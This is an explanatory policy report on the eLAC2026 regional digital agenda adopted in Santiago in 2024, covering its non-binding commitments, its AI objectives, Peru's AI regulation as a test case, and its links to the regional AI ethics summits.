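# eLAC2026: the 2024 Santiago ministerial conference and its commitments on AI governance

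## What was agreed in Santiago and how far it binds governments

eLAC2026 is the digital agenda that governments of Latin America and the Caribbean adopted in Santiago, Chile, on 8 November 2024 to set their shared priorities for two years. Its 38 objectives and ten numerical targets range over internet access, cybersecurity, data protection, artificial intelligence (AI) and the digitalisation of business and the state. Its term is now ending. On 2 December 2026 governments meeting in São Paulo adopted a successor, eLAC2028, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026).

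The United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish), based in Santiago, is the secretariat for both agendas. eLAC is the process by which the region's governments agree a common digital agenda and renew it at ministerial conferences. ECLAC's web page *Digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean* traces the process to a declaration that countries of the region approved at Florianópolis, Brazil, in July 2000, and to preparations for the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The first plan, eLAC2007, came out of a meeting in Rio de Janeiro in 2005. New plans have followed every two or three years.

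### The conference of November 2024

ECLAC convened the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society in Latin America and the Caribbean for 7 and 8 November 2024. Its documents differ on how many governments attended. *eLAC Begins a New Stage Centered on Concrete Actions and Projects* (2024), ECLAC's press release from the closing day, gives 41 countries, 23 of them Latin American or Caribbean. *Report of the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2025), ECLAC's official record from the following April, lists 33, made up of 22 from the region, six ECLAC members from elsewhere (Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States) and five observer states. The official record is the better evidence because it names each delegate, but its list is based on what participants entered in a register and could have missed a delegation.

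Eleven countries of the region are not on that list, including Argentina, the largest of them, Venezuela, Haiti and Nicaragua. Argentina had attended the previous conference, in Montevideo in 2022, and became a vice-chair there, according to ECLAC's *Report of the Eighth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2023). The absent countries took no part in adopting the Santiago texts, although the regional targets cover them too. Turnout was still well above that in Montevideo, where the list has only 13 countries.

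Many delegations at the ministerial conference were not led by ministers. Chile's foreign minister, Alberto van Klaveren, and Colombia's minister for information and communications technologies, Mauricio Lizcano, headed their delegations, and Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala and Peru sent deputy ministers. Most of the other delegations were led by a director, a regulator or a diplomat, and Honduras registered a computing specialist as its representative. Officials of that rank can join a consensus, but they can seldom promise new laws or money on behalf of their governments.

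The participating countries adopted three texts: eLAC2026 itself, the 2024 Santiago Declaration and agreement 1(IX). The 2024 declaration adopts the eLAC2026 agenda and is separate from the declaration on the ethics of AI that came out of a Santiago forum in October 2023. Agreement 1(IX) is procedural and contains no policy commitment. In its two operative paragraphs, governments added "the Digital Transformation" to the conference's name and told the secretariat to submit the agreement to the Committee of the Whole, a body of ECLAC's member states, in New York in 2025. The committee met on 28 October 2025 and adopted ECLAC's *Programme of Work and Priorities of the Economic Commission for Latin America* (2025), and the São Paulo conference used the new name.

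### How the agenda is built

The text in ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2026)* (2024) has six parts. Three "axes" cover what a digital economy needs to work, and three "thematic pillars" cover what governments want to use it for.

| Part | Subject | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 | Meaningful connectivity and digital infrastructure | 1–3 |
| Axis 2 | Governance and digital security | 4–9 |
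| Axis 3 | Innovation, emerging technologies and AI | 10–15 |
| Pillar 1 | Productive development | 16–22 |
| Pillar 2 | Well-being | 23–30 |
| Pillar 3 | Digital transformation of the state | 31–38 |

"Meaningful" connectivity here means an affordable connection that is good enough to be useful, and the devices and skills to use it.

Each objective has a title and about a sentence of explanation, and nearly all open with a verb such as "support", "foster" or "develop". None of the 38 objectives includes a figure or a date. The figures are in a separate table of ten targets, each with a baseline and an indicator, but the table has no column linking targets to objectives. One target concerns AI and another cybersecurity, but none covers data protection, which appears only in the objectives.

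eLAC2024 had 31 goals, only one of which mentioned AI. Rovira's *Towards a New Regional Digital Agenda*, a set of ECLAC slides from before the Santiago meeting, listed 35 objectives for the new agenda. The list grew as governments negotiated, and the final text has 38 objectives, four of them wholly about AI.

### Who follows it up

Governments also wrote a follow-up mechanism into eLAC2026, which they had not done in the text of eLAC2024. The mechanism has four levels, and ECLAC supports it.

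The Ministerial Conference is at the top. It evaluates whether the region has achieved the objectives and can change the mechanism itself, but it cannot order a government to do anything. Because it meets about every two years, it judges one agenda at the same meeting that adopts the next, when it is too late for corrections.

Between conferences the Presiding Officers act as the executive. They supervise activities, speak for the agenda in other forums, approve working groups and draw up a programme of work. They can also propose committees and admit companies, technical bodies and civil society organisations as observers. ECLAC says on its web page that they are also responsible for "ensuring compliance with the agreements reached", but that phrase is not in the text that governments adopted, and the officers have no instrument for ensuring compliance. ECLAC also describes a Measurement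 Commission that monitors progress, which the adopted text does not mention either. It may continue the committee that Virginia Pardo, of Uruguay's e-government agency AGESIC, mentioned in Santiago when she reported on progress under eLAC2024.

The agenda provides for eight officers, two from each of four subregions: the Andean countries, Central America and Mexico, the Southern Cone, and the Caribbean. The conference elected seven. Chile took the chair, and the six vice-chairs were Uruguay, Brazil, Peru, Colombia, Trinidad and Tobago and the Dominican Republic. Colombia and Peru fill the Andean places, and the two island states fill the Caribbean ones. The Southern Cone has three officers if Brazil is counted there. Central America and Mexico have none, although six of their governments attended. The Dominican Republic could be counted with Central America, since it is a member of that subregion's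 integration system, but both groups would then be one officer short. The mismatch may have arisen only because the conference elected its officers at the start of the meeting and adopted the text containing the rule at the end.

National focal points are the contact people or institutions in each country. They organise their country's participation, provide the means for it to be represented at meetings and identify people to coordinate the working groups. The agenda gives them no authority over the ministries that would have to carry out the objectives.

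The working groups do most of the joint work. Countries choose the participants, and each group has a coordinator and a specific task, such as exchanging experience, building networks or developing regional projects. *La Agenda Digital Regional eLAC* (Llinás Vargas, 2026) listed four groups in April 2026, on AI, the digital economy, meaningful connectivity and the Caribbean. Pardo's examples from the 2022–2024 period had included a group on preventing cybercrime, which is not among the four. Marco Llinás Vargas, who heads ECLAC's production division, also presented the AI group's guide for public bodies that want to use AI. Officials who use the guide work through three phases and ten steps, decide at certain points whether to continue, and compare AI with solutions that don't use it. Public bodies don't have to follow the guide.

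As technical secretariat, ECLAC supports the officers, helps organise the working groups, writes studies, develops indicators and prepares the conferences. It runs two further instruments for the agenda:

- The Digital Development Observatory gathers and publishes comparable data. By April 2026 it covered 33 countries with more than 83 indicators, 15 of them on AI, by Llinás Vargas's count. On measuring progress towards the objectives, the agenda's promise is only that "the necessary efforts will be made". The Observatory can show that a country lags on an indicator, provided that the data exist, and it can require nothing of that country.
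- The Policy Lab for the Digital Transformation opened on the first day of the Santiago meeting. It develops methods and tools for designing policy. ECLAC's *eLAC* (2026), a briefing note from March of that year, mentions a simulator for exploring how digitalisation might proceed in different economic sectors, and methods for "sandboxes", in which authorities try out rules on a small scale. Governments may use these or leave them alone.

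### What force the agenda has

The operative part of ECLAC's *Santiago Declaration* (2024) consists of seven paragraphs under the words "Resolve to". In the first two, the representatives adopt eLAC2026 and undertake to continue strengthening regional digital cooperation. The other five recognise contributions, thank the host countries and invite companies, civil society and development banks to help with implementation. The declaration has no provision for signature, ratification or entry into force, as a treaty normally would. The Montevideo declaration of 2022 was more definite in one respect, because governments resolved to draw up a programme of cooperation activities for 2022–2024. The corresponding Santiago paragraph has no such clause, and the programme of work appears only among the tasks of the Presiding Officers.

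The agenda itself rarely uses mandatory language for individual countries. Its firmest duties are administrative. Each country "must appoint or endorse" a focal point and is responsible for telling the secretariat when its representatives change. A government can meet both duties without acting on AI or cybersecurity.

No country has a duty to report on its progress. The closest provision is objective 8, on developing ways to measure digital transformation and sharing experience of doing so, but it does not specify a form of report, a date or a recipient. Pardo gave a progress report in Santiago, but did so as chair of the process and covered the process as a whole.

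The agenda also sets no budget and creates no regional fund. Under objective 7, governments are to secure "commensurate resources" for the institutions that run digital policy, and objective 1 mentions universal access funds, which pay for networks in places the market does not serve. Neither objective specifies an amount. The agenda contains no penalties, and the word "compliance" in objective 6 refers to the rules on personal data.

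The targets do not make individual governments responsible either. A note under the table describes the benchmarks as "regional rather than national" and based on regional averages and available information. That information is sometimes limited. The baseline for 5G coverage, for example, is an average of only eight countries. Even the three targets that count countries do not specify which ones must act, so if the region falls short of 30 national cybersecurity strategies, no single government has missed a target. Even if all 22 governments on the Santiago attendance list adopted a strategy, eight of the eleven absent governments would also have to adopt one to reach 30.

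ECLAC cannot enforce the agenda because its terms of reference, printed in its *Rules of Procedure of the Commission*, require that it "takes no action in respect to any country" without that government's agreement. ECLAC's *Monitoreo de la Agenda Digital para América Latina y el Caribe eLAC2018* described the agenda from that earlier round as a political commitment and a shared vision, and Llinás Vargas calls eLAC an "institutional arrangement". eLAC2026 is also a political commitment. Others can press a government on what it did about objective 10 or objective 6, but nobody can establish that it breached the agenda.

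### Whether such agendas are worth having

At the close of the Santiago conference, Llinás Vargas announced a new stage in which eLAC would "prioritize action and concrete projects", and Claudio Araya, Chile's undersecretary for telecommunications, said, "We want to start taking action". ECLAC put the same promise in the headline of its press release. The two officials in charge were not attacking the process, but their promise of action after 19 years of agendas suggests they thought earlier rounds had produced too little of it.

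The text is open to criticism because the governments that make the commitments also judge whether they have met them. The secretariat that measures progress also serves the agenda, helps to prepare the next one, and depends on governments' consent. Objectives without dates can be reworded and carried from one agenda to the next without anyone having to declare that they failed.

Defenders mostly cite cooperation and the need for a common regional position, rather than compliance. Pardo told the conference that the working groups had helped countries cooperate and share their experience. In its March 2026 briefing note, ECLAC argued that the rules for AI are under debate worldwide and that the region needs common positions if it is to be heard. Van Klaveren had made much the same point in Santiago. 24 Horas reported that Llinás Vargas said in São Paulo that Latin America should speak "con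 una sola voz" (with one voice) in international forums on AI despite its ideological differences. Panellists in Montevideo had gone further in 2022, saying that the greatest mistake would be for each country to make its plan alone.

Another argument for an agreement without penalties is that it is easier for governments to join, and the attendance figures support this up to a point. Governments as far apart as those of Cuba and El Salvador attended the conference that adopted eLAC2026. The number of countries rose from 13 in Montevideo to 22 or 23 in Santiago, and 24 approved eLAC2028, according to *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (Rodríguez, 2026). It is a reasonable guess that binding terms would have kept some of them away.

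The defence is stronger for some objectives than for others. Under objective 13, on international collaboration on AI, much of what governments undertook to do is meet and exchange information. Objective 6 calls for solid data protection frameworks, which have to come from national legislatures and regulators, and the eLAC bodies have no power over them.

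## What the agenda asks for on AI, cybersecurity and data

Objectives 10 to 15 of the agenda deal with AI and other emerging technologies, and clauses in objectives 3 and 19 cover the computing power that AI needs. ECLAC's text does not specify which ministry or agency should carry them out, so the table lists the bodies that would normally have the powers to do so. Its last column lists evidence that would show action beyond an announcement.

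| Objective | What governments agreed to do | Who would have to act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10. Ethical and responsible frameworks | Establish guidelines and regulations for developing and using AI | Legislature, digital ministry, regulators | Published guidelines, rules in force, records of supervision |
| 11. Well-being and production | Explore and implement AI in areas such as health, education and climate, and support its adoption in key industries | Ministries for each sector | Systems in routine use, with measured results |
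| 12. Skills and research | Invest in AI research, education and training | Finance, education and science ministries, universities | Money spent, projects funded, people trained |
| 13. International collaboration | Take part in global, regional and national AI initiatives | Foreign and digital ministries | Data, infrastructure or training that an initiative produced |
| 14. Emerging technologies | Encourage use of AI, quantum computing and internet-connected devices | Production ministries, public agencies | Surveys of use by firms and public bodies |
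| 15. Digital public goods | Share software, AI models and data based on open standards | Public bodies that own them | Openly licensed releases that others reuse |
| 3 and 19. Computing clauses | Increase processing power for AI and develop national computing capacity | Finance and telecommunications ministries, universities | Installed capacity, and the terms on which local users get access |

### Objective 10: rules for AI

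Under objective 10, governments are to establish "guidelines and regulations", so a country that has published only an ethics guide has met only part of the objective. The rules are to prioritize human rights, fundamental freedoms, democracy, the rule of law, privacy, transparency, equity, well-being and development. They should also ensure "model security", mitigate bias, avoid reproducing inequalities in the digital environment, encourage innovation and be flexible enough to adapt as the technology changes.

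The agenda doesn't rank these nine values, which makes the list a poor guide when two of them conflict. It includes both development and human rights, so a government could cite objective 10 about as easily for loosening a rule to attract investment as for tightening it to protect those rights.

The flexibility clause leaves similar room for interpretation. A legislature could use it to keep the means of protection flexible, fixing people's rights in a statute and leaving technical standards to a ministry, which can revise them faster. A government could also use it to justify exemptions or long delays. Objective 10 reads as if governments could achieve all its aims at once, but the 2024 Santiago Declaration is more explicit about the trade-off, since its preamble refers to balancing the protection of people with incentives for technological progress.

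### What "model security" means

The phrase "ensuring model security" translates "garantizando la seguridad de los modelos" in CEPAL's *Informe de la Novena Conferencia Ministerial sobre la Sociedad de la Información* (2025). Spanish uses *seguridad* for both security and safety. In discussions of AI, security usually means protecting a model from people who would steal it, tamper with it or trick it, while safety usually means protecting people from harm that the model may cause, including when nobody has attacked it.

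ECLAC's translators chose between "security" and "safety" by context, translating the same Spanish noun as "security" in objective 4 ("digital security") and "safety" in objective 5 ("child safety online"). Grammar gives some support to "security" in objective 10. In objectives 5 and 6, the words after *seguridad de* name what needs protection (children, personal information), and on that pattern objective 10 is about protecting models. But Spanish speakers also use the construction for things that could do harm, as in *seguridad de los productos* (product safety). The neighbouring phrases about bias and inequality favour this second reading, since they concern harm to people.

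The Spanish text supports the claim that governments wanted AI rules to protect models from attack, and it is also compatible with a wider duty to protect people from unsafe models. It is not enough to show that the region committed itself to "AI safety" in the sense of preventing catastrophic failures, because the agenda has no other provision on that subject.

### Using, building and sharing AI

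Under Objective 11, governments are to "explore and implement" applications. This is a low minimum, because a pilot in one hospital would count as exploration. Better evidence of progress would be a system that staff still use after the pilot funding ends, with figures on whether patients or pupils are better off. The English version puts "an emphasis on local solutions and entrepreneurship", while the Spanish original only includes their promotion (*incluida la promoción*), which gives local firms slightly less weight.

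Objective 12 uses the word "invest", which implies spending, so a fair test of it would compare budgets for AI research and teaching before and after November 2024. Courses on using imported products would cover only part of the objective, which also includes research and solutions that fit local needs.

Almost any government can meet objective 13, because it need only participate in initiatives that shape AI for the benefit of humanity. Joint regional projects would count, but it is less clear whether Peru's memorandum with the United States does. ABC Color's *Perú firma memorando para importar y adoptar IA de EE.UU* (2026) reported in September that Peru had undertaken to import and adopt US technology and to help connect American AI suppliers with Peruvian partners. This is international collaboration, and it may bring in infrastructure, which objective 13 mentions, but it gives Peru little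 obvious say in how AI is developed.

Objective 14 largely repeats objective 11 for a wider group of technologies. It usefully adds the phrase "real and effective use", which suggests measuring what firms and agencies do with a technology rather than how many licences they bought.

Objective 15 covers the sharing of AI models as well as software and data. It may conflict with objective 10, because a developer who has released a model openly can't recall the copies if someone later finds a dangerous flaw. The agenda has no rule for deciding which models are suitable for release.

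The two computing clauses also differ in purpose. Objective 3 lists processing power for AI among the infrastructure that governments should finance and deploy, alongside data centres and mobile networks. Objective 19 links computing capacity to "digital sovereignty", a term the agenda does not define but which usually means a country's control over the digital systems it depends on. A foreign-owned data centre could satisfy objective 3 but do little for objective 19. The Spanish text of objective 19 uses *fomentar* (to encourage), which is weaker than "develop" in the English version.

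### What the agenda leaves out

None of the 38 objectives deals with testing advanced models before release, reporting AI incidents, or loss of human control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The agenda also doesn't address human oversight of automated decisions, independent audits of AI, or liability for damage caused by AI. It does cover some related harms: the effects of technological change on workers (objective 26), the harmful effects of digital technologies on individuals (objective 28), and disinformation (objective 29).

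There is a fairly good case for leaving out the testing of the most advanced models, because they come from outside the region, where its regulators have little leverage, and a two-year agenda has to be selective. The case for leaving out incident reporting is weaker, because a bank or hospital can report the failure of an imported system as easily as that of a local one. Countries that buy the same products would also gain from sharing those reports, and the agenda's working groups already exist to exchange experience.

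### The security and data rules behind an AI law

Suppose a welfare office uses AI to decide which families receive a benefit. A rule against bias will do little to make those decisions fair if poor households are missing from the office's records, and the office may need a legal basis for combining those records with health or tax data. Even a fair model becomes unreliable if an intruder can alter its inputs. These problems fall under the agenda's objectives 37, 6 and 4.

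Under Objective 4, which covers digital security, governments are to use policies, standards and strategies to make systems and critical infrastructure more resilient, and to improve the security knowledge of citizens and officials. Cybersecurity agencies would lead, but the operators of power grids, hospitals and networks would have to do much of the work. A published strategy is the easiest evidence to find, but exercises, recovery times after attacks and budgeted funding would be better evidence of resilience.

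Under objective 6, countries are to develop solid frameworks and governance mechanisms that protect privacy, transparency and the security of personal information. ECLAC's English version adds that they should "clearly delineate steps for compliance". The Spanish wording, "acciones claras para su cumplimiento", is broader and can include enforcement by the authorities. On that reading, a law without a working regulator would not meet the objective. Evidence that a country had met it would include a data protection authority with staff and powers, and that authority's decisions in actual cases.

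Under Objective 37, public bodies are to share their data and use it to make decisions while ensuring privacy, security and interoperability (the ability of their systems to exchange data). Most of the work would fall to the digital government authority and each ministry that holds records. Evidence of progress would include inventories of datasets, quality standards and agreements on who may use which data. Without these, an agency would struggle to check what data went into a model it has bought or built.

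### Peru as a test of objective 10

Peru published its AI law, Law 31814, in July 2023 (Congreso de la República). The prime minister's office (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros) published the law's regulation, the *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025), on 9 September 2025. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Observatorio Legislativo CELE, which analyses legislation affecting freedom of expression, finds that the regulation contains the more important and detailed rules and broadly follows the risk-based model of the European Union's AI Act.

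The regulation sorts uses of AI into three levels, as Hiperderecho's *IA en el Peru Reglamento listo datos pendientes* (2025) also explains. Some uses are illegal, high-risk uses are legal under conditions, and everything else is an acceptable risk. The high-risk group includes decisions on hiring, credit, social programmes and access to health care.

| Part of objective 10 | What Peru's regulation provides | Main limit |
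|---|---|---|
| Human rights and freedoms | Bans manipulative AI, mass surveillance without a legal basis and crime prediction from personality profiles | Investigators may use real-time biometric identification for a long list of serious crimes |
| Democracy and the rule of law | Mentions democratic values under transparency and legal principles under human oversight | Creates no separate duty on democracy |
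| Equity and bias | Requires measures to prevent and correct discriminatory results | Private firms may choose whether to assess the impact of high-risk systems |
| Privacy | Applies data protection law to AI | Relies on the data protection authority to enforce it |
| Transparency | Requires developers or deployers of high-risk systems to tell users their purpose and the decisions they can make | Protects trade secrets |
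| Model security | Requires public bodies to manage risks and audit systems before and during use | Places no equivalent audit duty on private firms |
| Innovation and flexibility | Creates a sandbox where the authorities may relax or waive rules | Leaves the exemptions to later rules |

On paper this covers most of objective 10, and in places it goes further. Trained staff must be able to stop, correct or override decisions made by high-risk systems that could significantly affect people in areas such as health, justice or finance. Public bodies must also manage AI incidents, although the regulation does not expressly require each one to be reported to a national authority.

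Peru's drafters used *seguridad* to mean both safety and security. A draft of the law, in LP Derecho's *Texto sustitutorio* (2023), included a principle of risk-based *seguridad* standards, which the 2025 regulation explains as identifying threats, vulnerabilities and other possible negative consequences. Another principle in the regulation requires systems to work properly and minimise the risks of misuse, while its section on *seguridad digital* lists encryption, model robustness and audits for vulnerabilities and bias. One country's usage can't settle the meaning of a regional text, but it shows that a government can readily use one word for both ideas.

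Peru's AI regulation is in force, but as of December 2026 its main duties do not yet bind much of the economy, because the deadlines depend on who is using the AI. *Tablero digital 2026* (Montezuma, 2026) explains that the first deadline for private firms fell on 10 September 2026 and covered health, education, justice, security, and economy and finance. The central government, congress and the courts had the same one-year period. Transport, commerce and labour follow in 2027, production, agriculture, energy and mining in 2028, and all remaining private uses in 2029. Small firms in the first group of sectors also get more time, and the main duties are optional for the smallest categories of municipality.

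The regulation also gave the digital government secretariat 180 working days from publication to approve ethics guidelines, and the prime minister's office one year to approve a national AI strategy and a data governance strategy, which together would complete the framework. The ethics guidelines are the most relevant to the agenda because objective 10 calls for guidelines as well as regulations.

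Peru's rules depend heavily on the areas covered by objectives 4, 6 and 37. The regulation gives separate roles in public bodies to a digital security officer, a personal data officer and a data governance officer. The data governance officer is responsible for the quality of the data used to train and feed AI systems. *Las empresas en Perú frente a la IA* (Morales Cáceres, 2026), which addresses companies, says the duties starting in September would require the personal data officer to be more involved.

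Enforcement depends on other laws too. The secretariat supervises compliance, but the regulation gives it no power to impose fines. It refers officials who fail to comply to the comptroller and passes suspected violations of rights to the competent authorities. The data protection law sets the penalties for breaches of data protection rules. A proposal from the Congreso de la República would add an article to Law 31814 making breaches of the AI rules punishable under each sector's regime, which suggests that its drafters saw a gap in enforcement.

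Peru approved a national cybersecurity strategy for 2026–2030 only in November 2026, according to Correo's *PCM aprueba Estrategia Nacional de Ciberseguridad 2026-2030 para proteger activos digitales* (2026). Governments adopted eLAC2028 about a week later. Peru can report the strategy under objective 4, but agencies must pay for it from their existing budgets. A specialist quoted in Bedoya Ramos's *Gobierno publica Estrategia Nacional de Ciberseguridad* (2026) wanted a dedicated budget line because "no existe la protección gratis" (there is no free protection). The AI regulation is funded the same way, so agencies that must now audit their AI systems have to find the money and specialists within their existing resources.

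None of this shows that eLAC2026 caused Peru to act. The law is 16 months older than the agenda. The case for influence on the regulation is slightly better, because the government held a consultation on the draft from 25 November to 6 December 2024, less than three weeks after the Santiago conference. Peru had also become a vice-chair at the conference, and Carlos Gutiérrez Cahuas, whose department in the prime minister's office helps to run the national AI centre, had spoken on a panel. But the government had published a draft earlier in 2024, and the final regulation refers to the ethical principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) without mentioning eLAC. Peru complied with much of objective 10, but it probably would have done so without the agenda.

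The first useful evidence of how the rules work in practice may come in 2027. The secretariat must report to a congressional committee by the end of each March on the previous year's progress with AI services and the national strategy. If the report covered audits, impact assessments and referrals to other authorities, it would show whether public bodies had begun to apply the rules, but the secretariat does not have to include that detail.

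Chairing the conference gave Chile no extra duty under objective 10. Peru passed a general law that left most of the detailed obligations to the executive, whereas Chile has pursued its AI rules through a bill that puts more of the detail to a vote in congress. That may give the rules a firmer legal basis, but the bill counts only as a proposal until congress enacts it. Claudio Araya said at the closing session that Chile would work with its neighbours to meet the agenda's objectives, but that assurance is not evidence of regulation either. Chile could meet the other half of objective 10 with guidelines, which do not need a new statute.

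## How the agenda relates to the regional AI summit declarations

Two documents share the name *Declaración de Santiago*. The first came out of a ministerial meeting on the ethics of AI on 23 and 24 October 2023 and deals only with AI. The second, of 8 November 2024, adopts eLAC2026 and gives political backing to the agenda's 38 objectives. They are easy to confuse because Chile hosted both meetings and both texts call for ethical and responsible AI. Governments agreed to work towards a regional AI council at the 2023 meeting but not at the 2024 one.

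A country's support for the 2023 summit declaration isn't evidence that it supports the agenda, or vice versa, because attendance differed. Argentina, Venezuela, Saint Lucia and Suriname took part in the 2023 summit but not the 2024 conference, while six countries, including Panama and Bolivia, attended only the 2024 conference.

### The AI meetings from Santiago to Santo Domingo

Chile organised the 2023 Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe with UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and CAF (the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean). In the summit's *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), the participants agreed to start analysing whether they needed new legal frameworks for AI. They also made monitoring AI's effects on workers a priority and favoured sharing computing capacity.

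The text refers to "signatory countries" but does not list them. La Región Hoy named 18 countries present on the opening day. Portus' *La Inteligencia Artificial (IA) en los puertos de América Latina* (2023) named 20, adding Cuba and Ecuador. *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Chile's investment agency, InvestChile, also gave 20. The higher figure is probably right, since both sources published it after the meeting ended.

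The main institutional result was a working group, led by Chile, intended as a step towards an intergovernmental AI council for the region. A year later, ministers made the working group permanent but did not mention the council in their declaration. The plan for the council seems to have lapsed without an announcement from any government.

Colombia convened the next meeting, in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024. The programme published by its digital ministry, MinTIC, *Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe por la Inteligencia Artificial*, scheduled the adoption of the declaration for the second morning, with the minister, Mauricio Lizcano, presiding. The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) of the Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe is the only one of the declarations that lists countries in its text. It names 17, including Argentina, Guyana, Suriname and Curaçao,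 none of which is on the attendance list for eLAC2026. Cuba entered a reservation about a paragraph thanking international organisations, because some of them do not represent every country in the region.

In the Cartagena declaration, countries mostly promised to exchange knowledge and good practice on computing capacity, AI in government, and training. A more specific promise was to share what they learned about building general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese, using data that reflect the region's cultures. They also wanted to coordinate their positions ahead of the UN's Global Digital Compact. They left the work plan to the Montevideo summit, which Uruguay was to host as the second in the series that Chile had begun.

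That summit took place on 3 and 4 October 2024, five weeks before the eLAC2026 conference. Uruguay's e-government agency, AGESIC, organised it with UNESCO and CAF. In the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024) of the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades sobre la Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial, ministers did four things:

- They approved a road map with five priority areas: rules and governance for AI, skills and jobs, vulnerable groups, infrastructure, and the environment, including climate change.
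- They made the working group a permanent forum, told it to coordinate the road map, and passed its leadership from Chile to Uruguay.
- They decided to hold a ministerial summit every year.
- They accepted an offer from UNESCO and CAF to go on supporting the working group as its technical secretariat, with technical and financial assistance for the road map.

It is harder to establish which countries agreed to all this, because the declaration does not list them. OECD's *Declaración de Santiago*, a catalogue page that also covers the later summits, names 15 countries for Montevideo, while Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reported 20 participants. The list of 15 is more reliable than the total of 20, but it may omit five countries.

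The summits immediately fell behind their annual schedule. Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) reported that the third summit was due in Santo Domingo on 2 and 3 October 2025, but it took place on 25 and 26 June 2026. By then the first road map, for 2024 and 2025, had expired.

More than 20 countries attended, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026). The summary in OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) describes a new road map for 2026–2027 with the same five areas, to be carried out over 12 months. The planned products are a regional group of specialists on disinformation and AI, a playbook for responding to disinformation incidents, an online course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. The Dominican Republic took over the working group for the period, according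 to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Governments also reaffirmed their Montevideo decisions to keep the working group permanent and to meet every year.

### Shared wording and formal links

In the preamble to the 2024 Santiago Declaration, governments recalled their joint efforts to foster "sound governance of artificial intelligence ecosystems" and recognised steps towards a framework for cooperation. They did not specify which efforts or steps.

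The first phrase is closest to the Cartagena declaration. One sentence in the Spanish text, CEPAL's *Declaración de Santiago*, combines governance, "ecosistemas de inteligencia artificial" and ethical and responsible use. The full title of the Cartagena declaration combines the same three elements, while the Montevideo declaration does not contain the word "ecosystem". The steps towards a cooperation framework fit Montevideo better, since ministers had just approved a road map there. Whoever drafted the paragraph probably had both meetings in mind.

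Still, governments chose not to name the summits. The same preamble names the Global Digital Compact and the Rio de Janeiro Commitment of 2005, so style alone does not explain the omission. One possible reason is that some governments may have been reluctant to endorse texts that others had negotiated. Five of the 22 governments from the region on ECLAC's attendance list (Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Bolivia, Grenada, and Trinidad and Tobago) are on none of the published country lists for the three earlier AI meetings.

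Objective 10 also resembles the summit texts. Like the Montevideo preamble, it combines human rights, fundamental freedoms, democracy, the rule of law and well-being with encouragement of innovation. The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all the summits cite or build on, had already made much of this vocabulary standard.

Objective 10 of the agenda is firmer on regulation than the summit declarations. In 2023 governments agreed to analyse whether they needed new rules, and in Cartagena they reaffirmed a commitment to promote governance frameworks. Under objective 10 they are to establish guidelines and regulations.

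The 2023 Santiago AI declaration, however, goes further than the agenda on some safeguards. Its principles for AI policy include human oversight, human decision-making and accountability, and it treats due diligence to prevent, mitigate or repair harm as an ethical minimum. eLAC2026 contains nothing on human oversight of AI, so anyone who wants to press a government on it can cite the regional commitment in the declaration instead.

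The summit declarations refer formally to eLAC, but not the reverse. In Cartagena, governments cited progress under eLAC and the need to avoid duplicating work. In Montevideo, they asked their national contact points to ensure "coordinación y convergencia", where appropriate, with eLAC and with Red Gealc, a network of the region's e-government authorities. eLAC2026 contains no instruction to work with the summits. Its working groups may build links with other forums, and its Presiding Officers may represent the agenda there, but they choose which forums.

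Attending an AI summit would count as participation under objective 13, which covers regional initiatives on AI. A government could therefore report its work on the Montevideo road map as progress under eLAC2026, but no eLAC objective requires it to follow the road map.

### Two tracks for one subject

| | eLAC | AI ethics summits |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All digital policy, with four objectives wholly about AI | AI only |
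| Countries | 22 or 23 from the region in 2024 | Between 15 and 20 in 2024, more than 20 in 2026 |
| Secretariat | ECLAC | UNESCO and CAF |
| Leadership | Presiding Officers chaired by Chile from 2024 | Working group led by Chile, then Uruguay, then the Dominican Republic |
| Meetings | About every two years | Annual on paper, three since 2023 |
| Plan | 38 objectives and ten regional targets | Road maps with five areas and a set of products |
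| Follow-up | Ministers evaluate the objectives, with data from ECLAC | Working group monitors the road map and ministers review it |

Of the 15 countries that the OECD lists for Montevideo, all but Curaçao also attended the eLAC2026 conference. The 14 governments in both tracks have two sets of meetings, contact points and plans on the same subject. Neither track can compel them to act, and ministers in Montevideo stressed each country's power to set its own policies.

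Because of the overlap, a national AI strategy can also easily be credited twice, as progress under objective 13 and as a result of the summits' work on governance, although the government may have written it for domestic reasons. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap for Ethical, Inclusive* (2026) traces the shared agenda from the 2023 Santiago declaration through Montevideo to Santo Domingo and does not include eLAC in that history. eTrade for all presents eLAC as "the primary space" in which the region's countries build a shared digital vision. That description is fair for digital policy as a whole, but the summits have at least as strong a claim to that role on AI.

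The tracks most plausibly duplicate each other in their working groups and guidance. Each track has a working group on AI, and each covers regulation, skills and infrastructure. An official planning an AI project can turn to UNESCO's readiness assessment, CAF's practical guide to AI policy or ECLAC's guide for public bodies. The first two concern national policy and the third concerns individual projects, but a small ministry would need time to work out which one to use.

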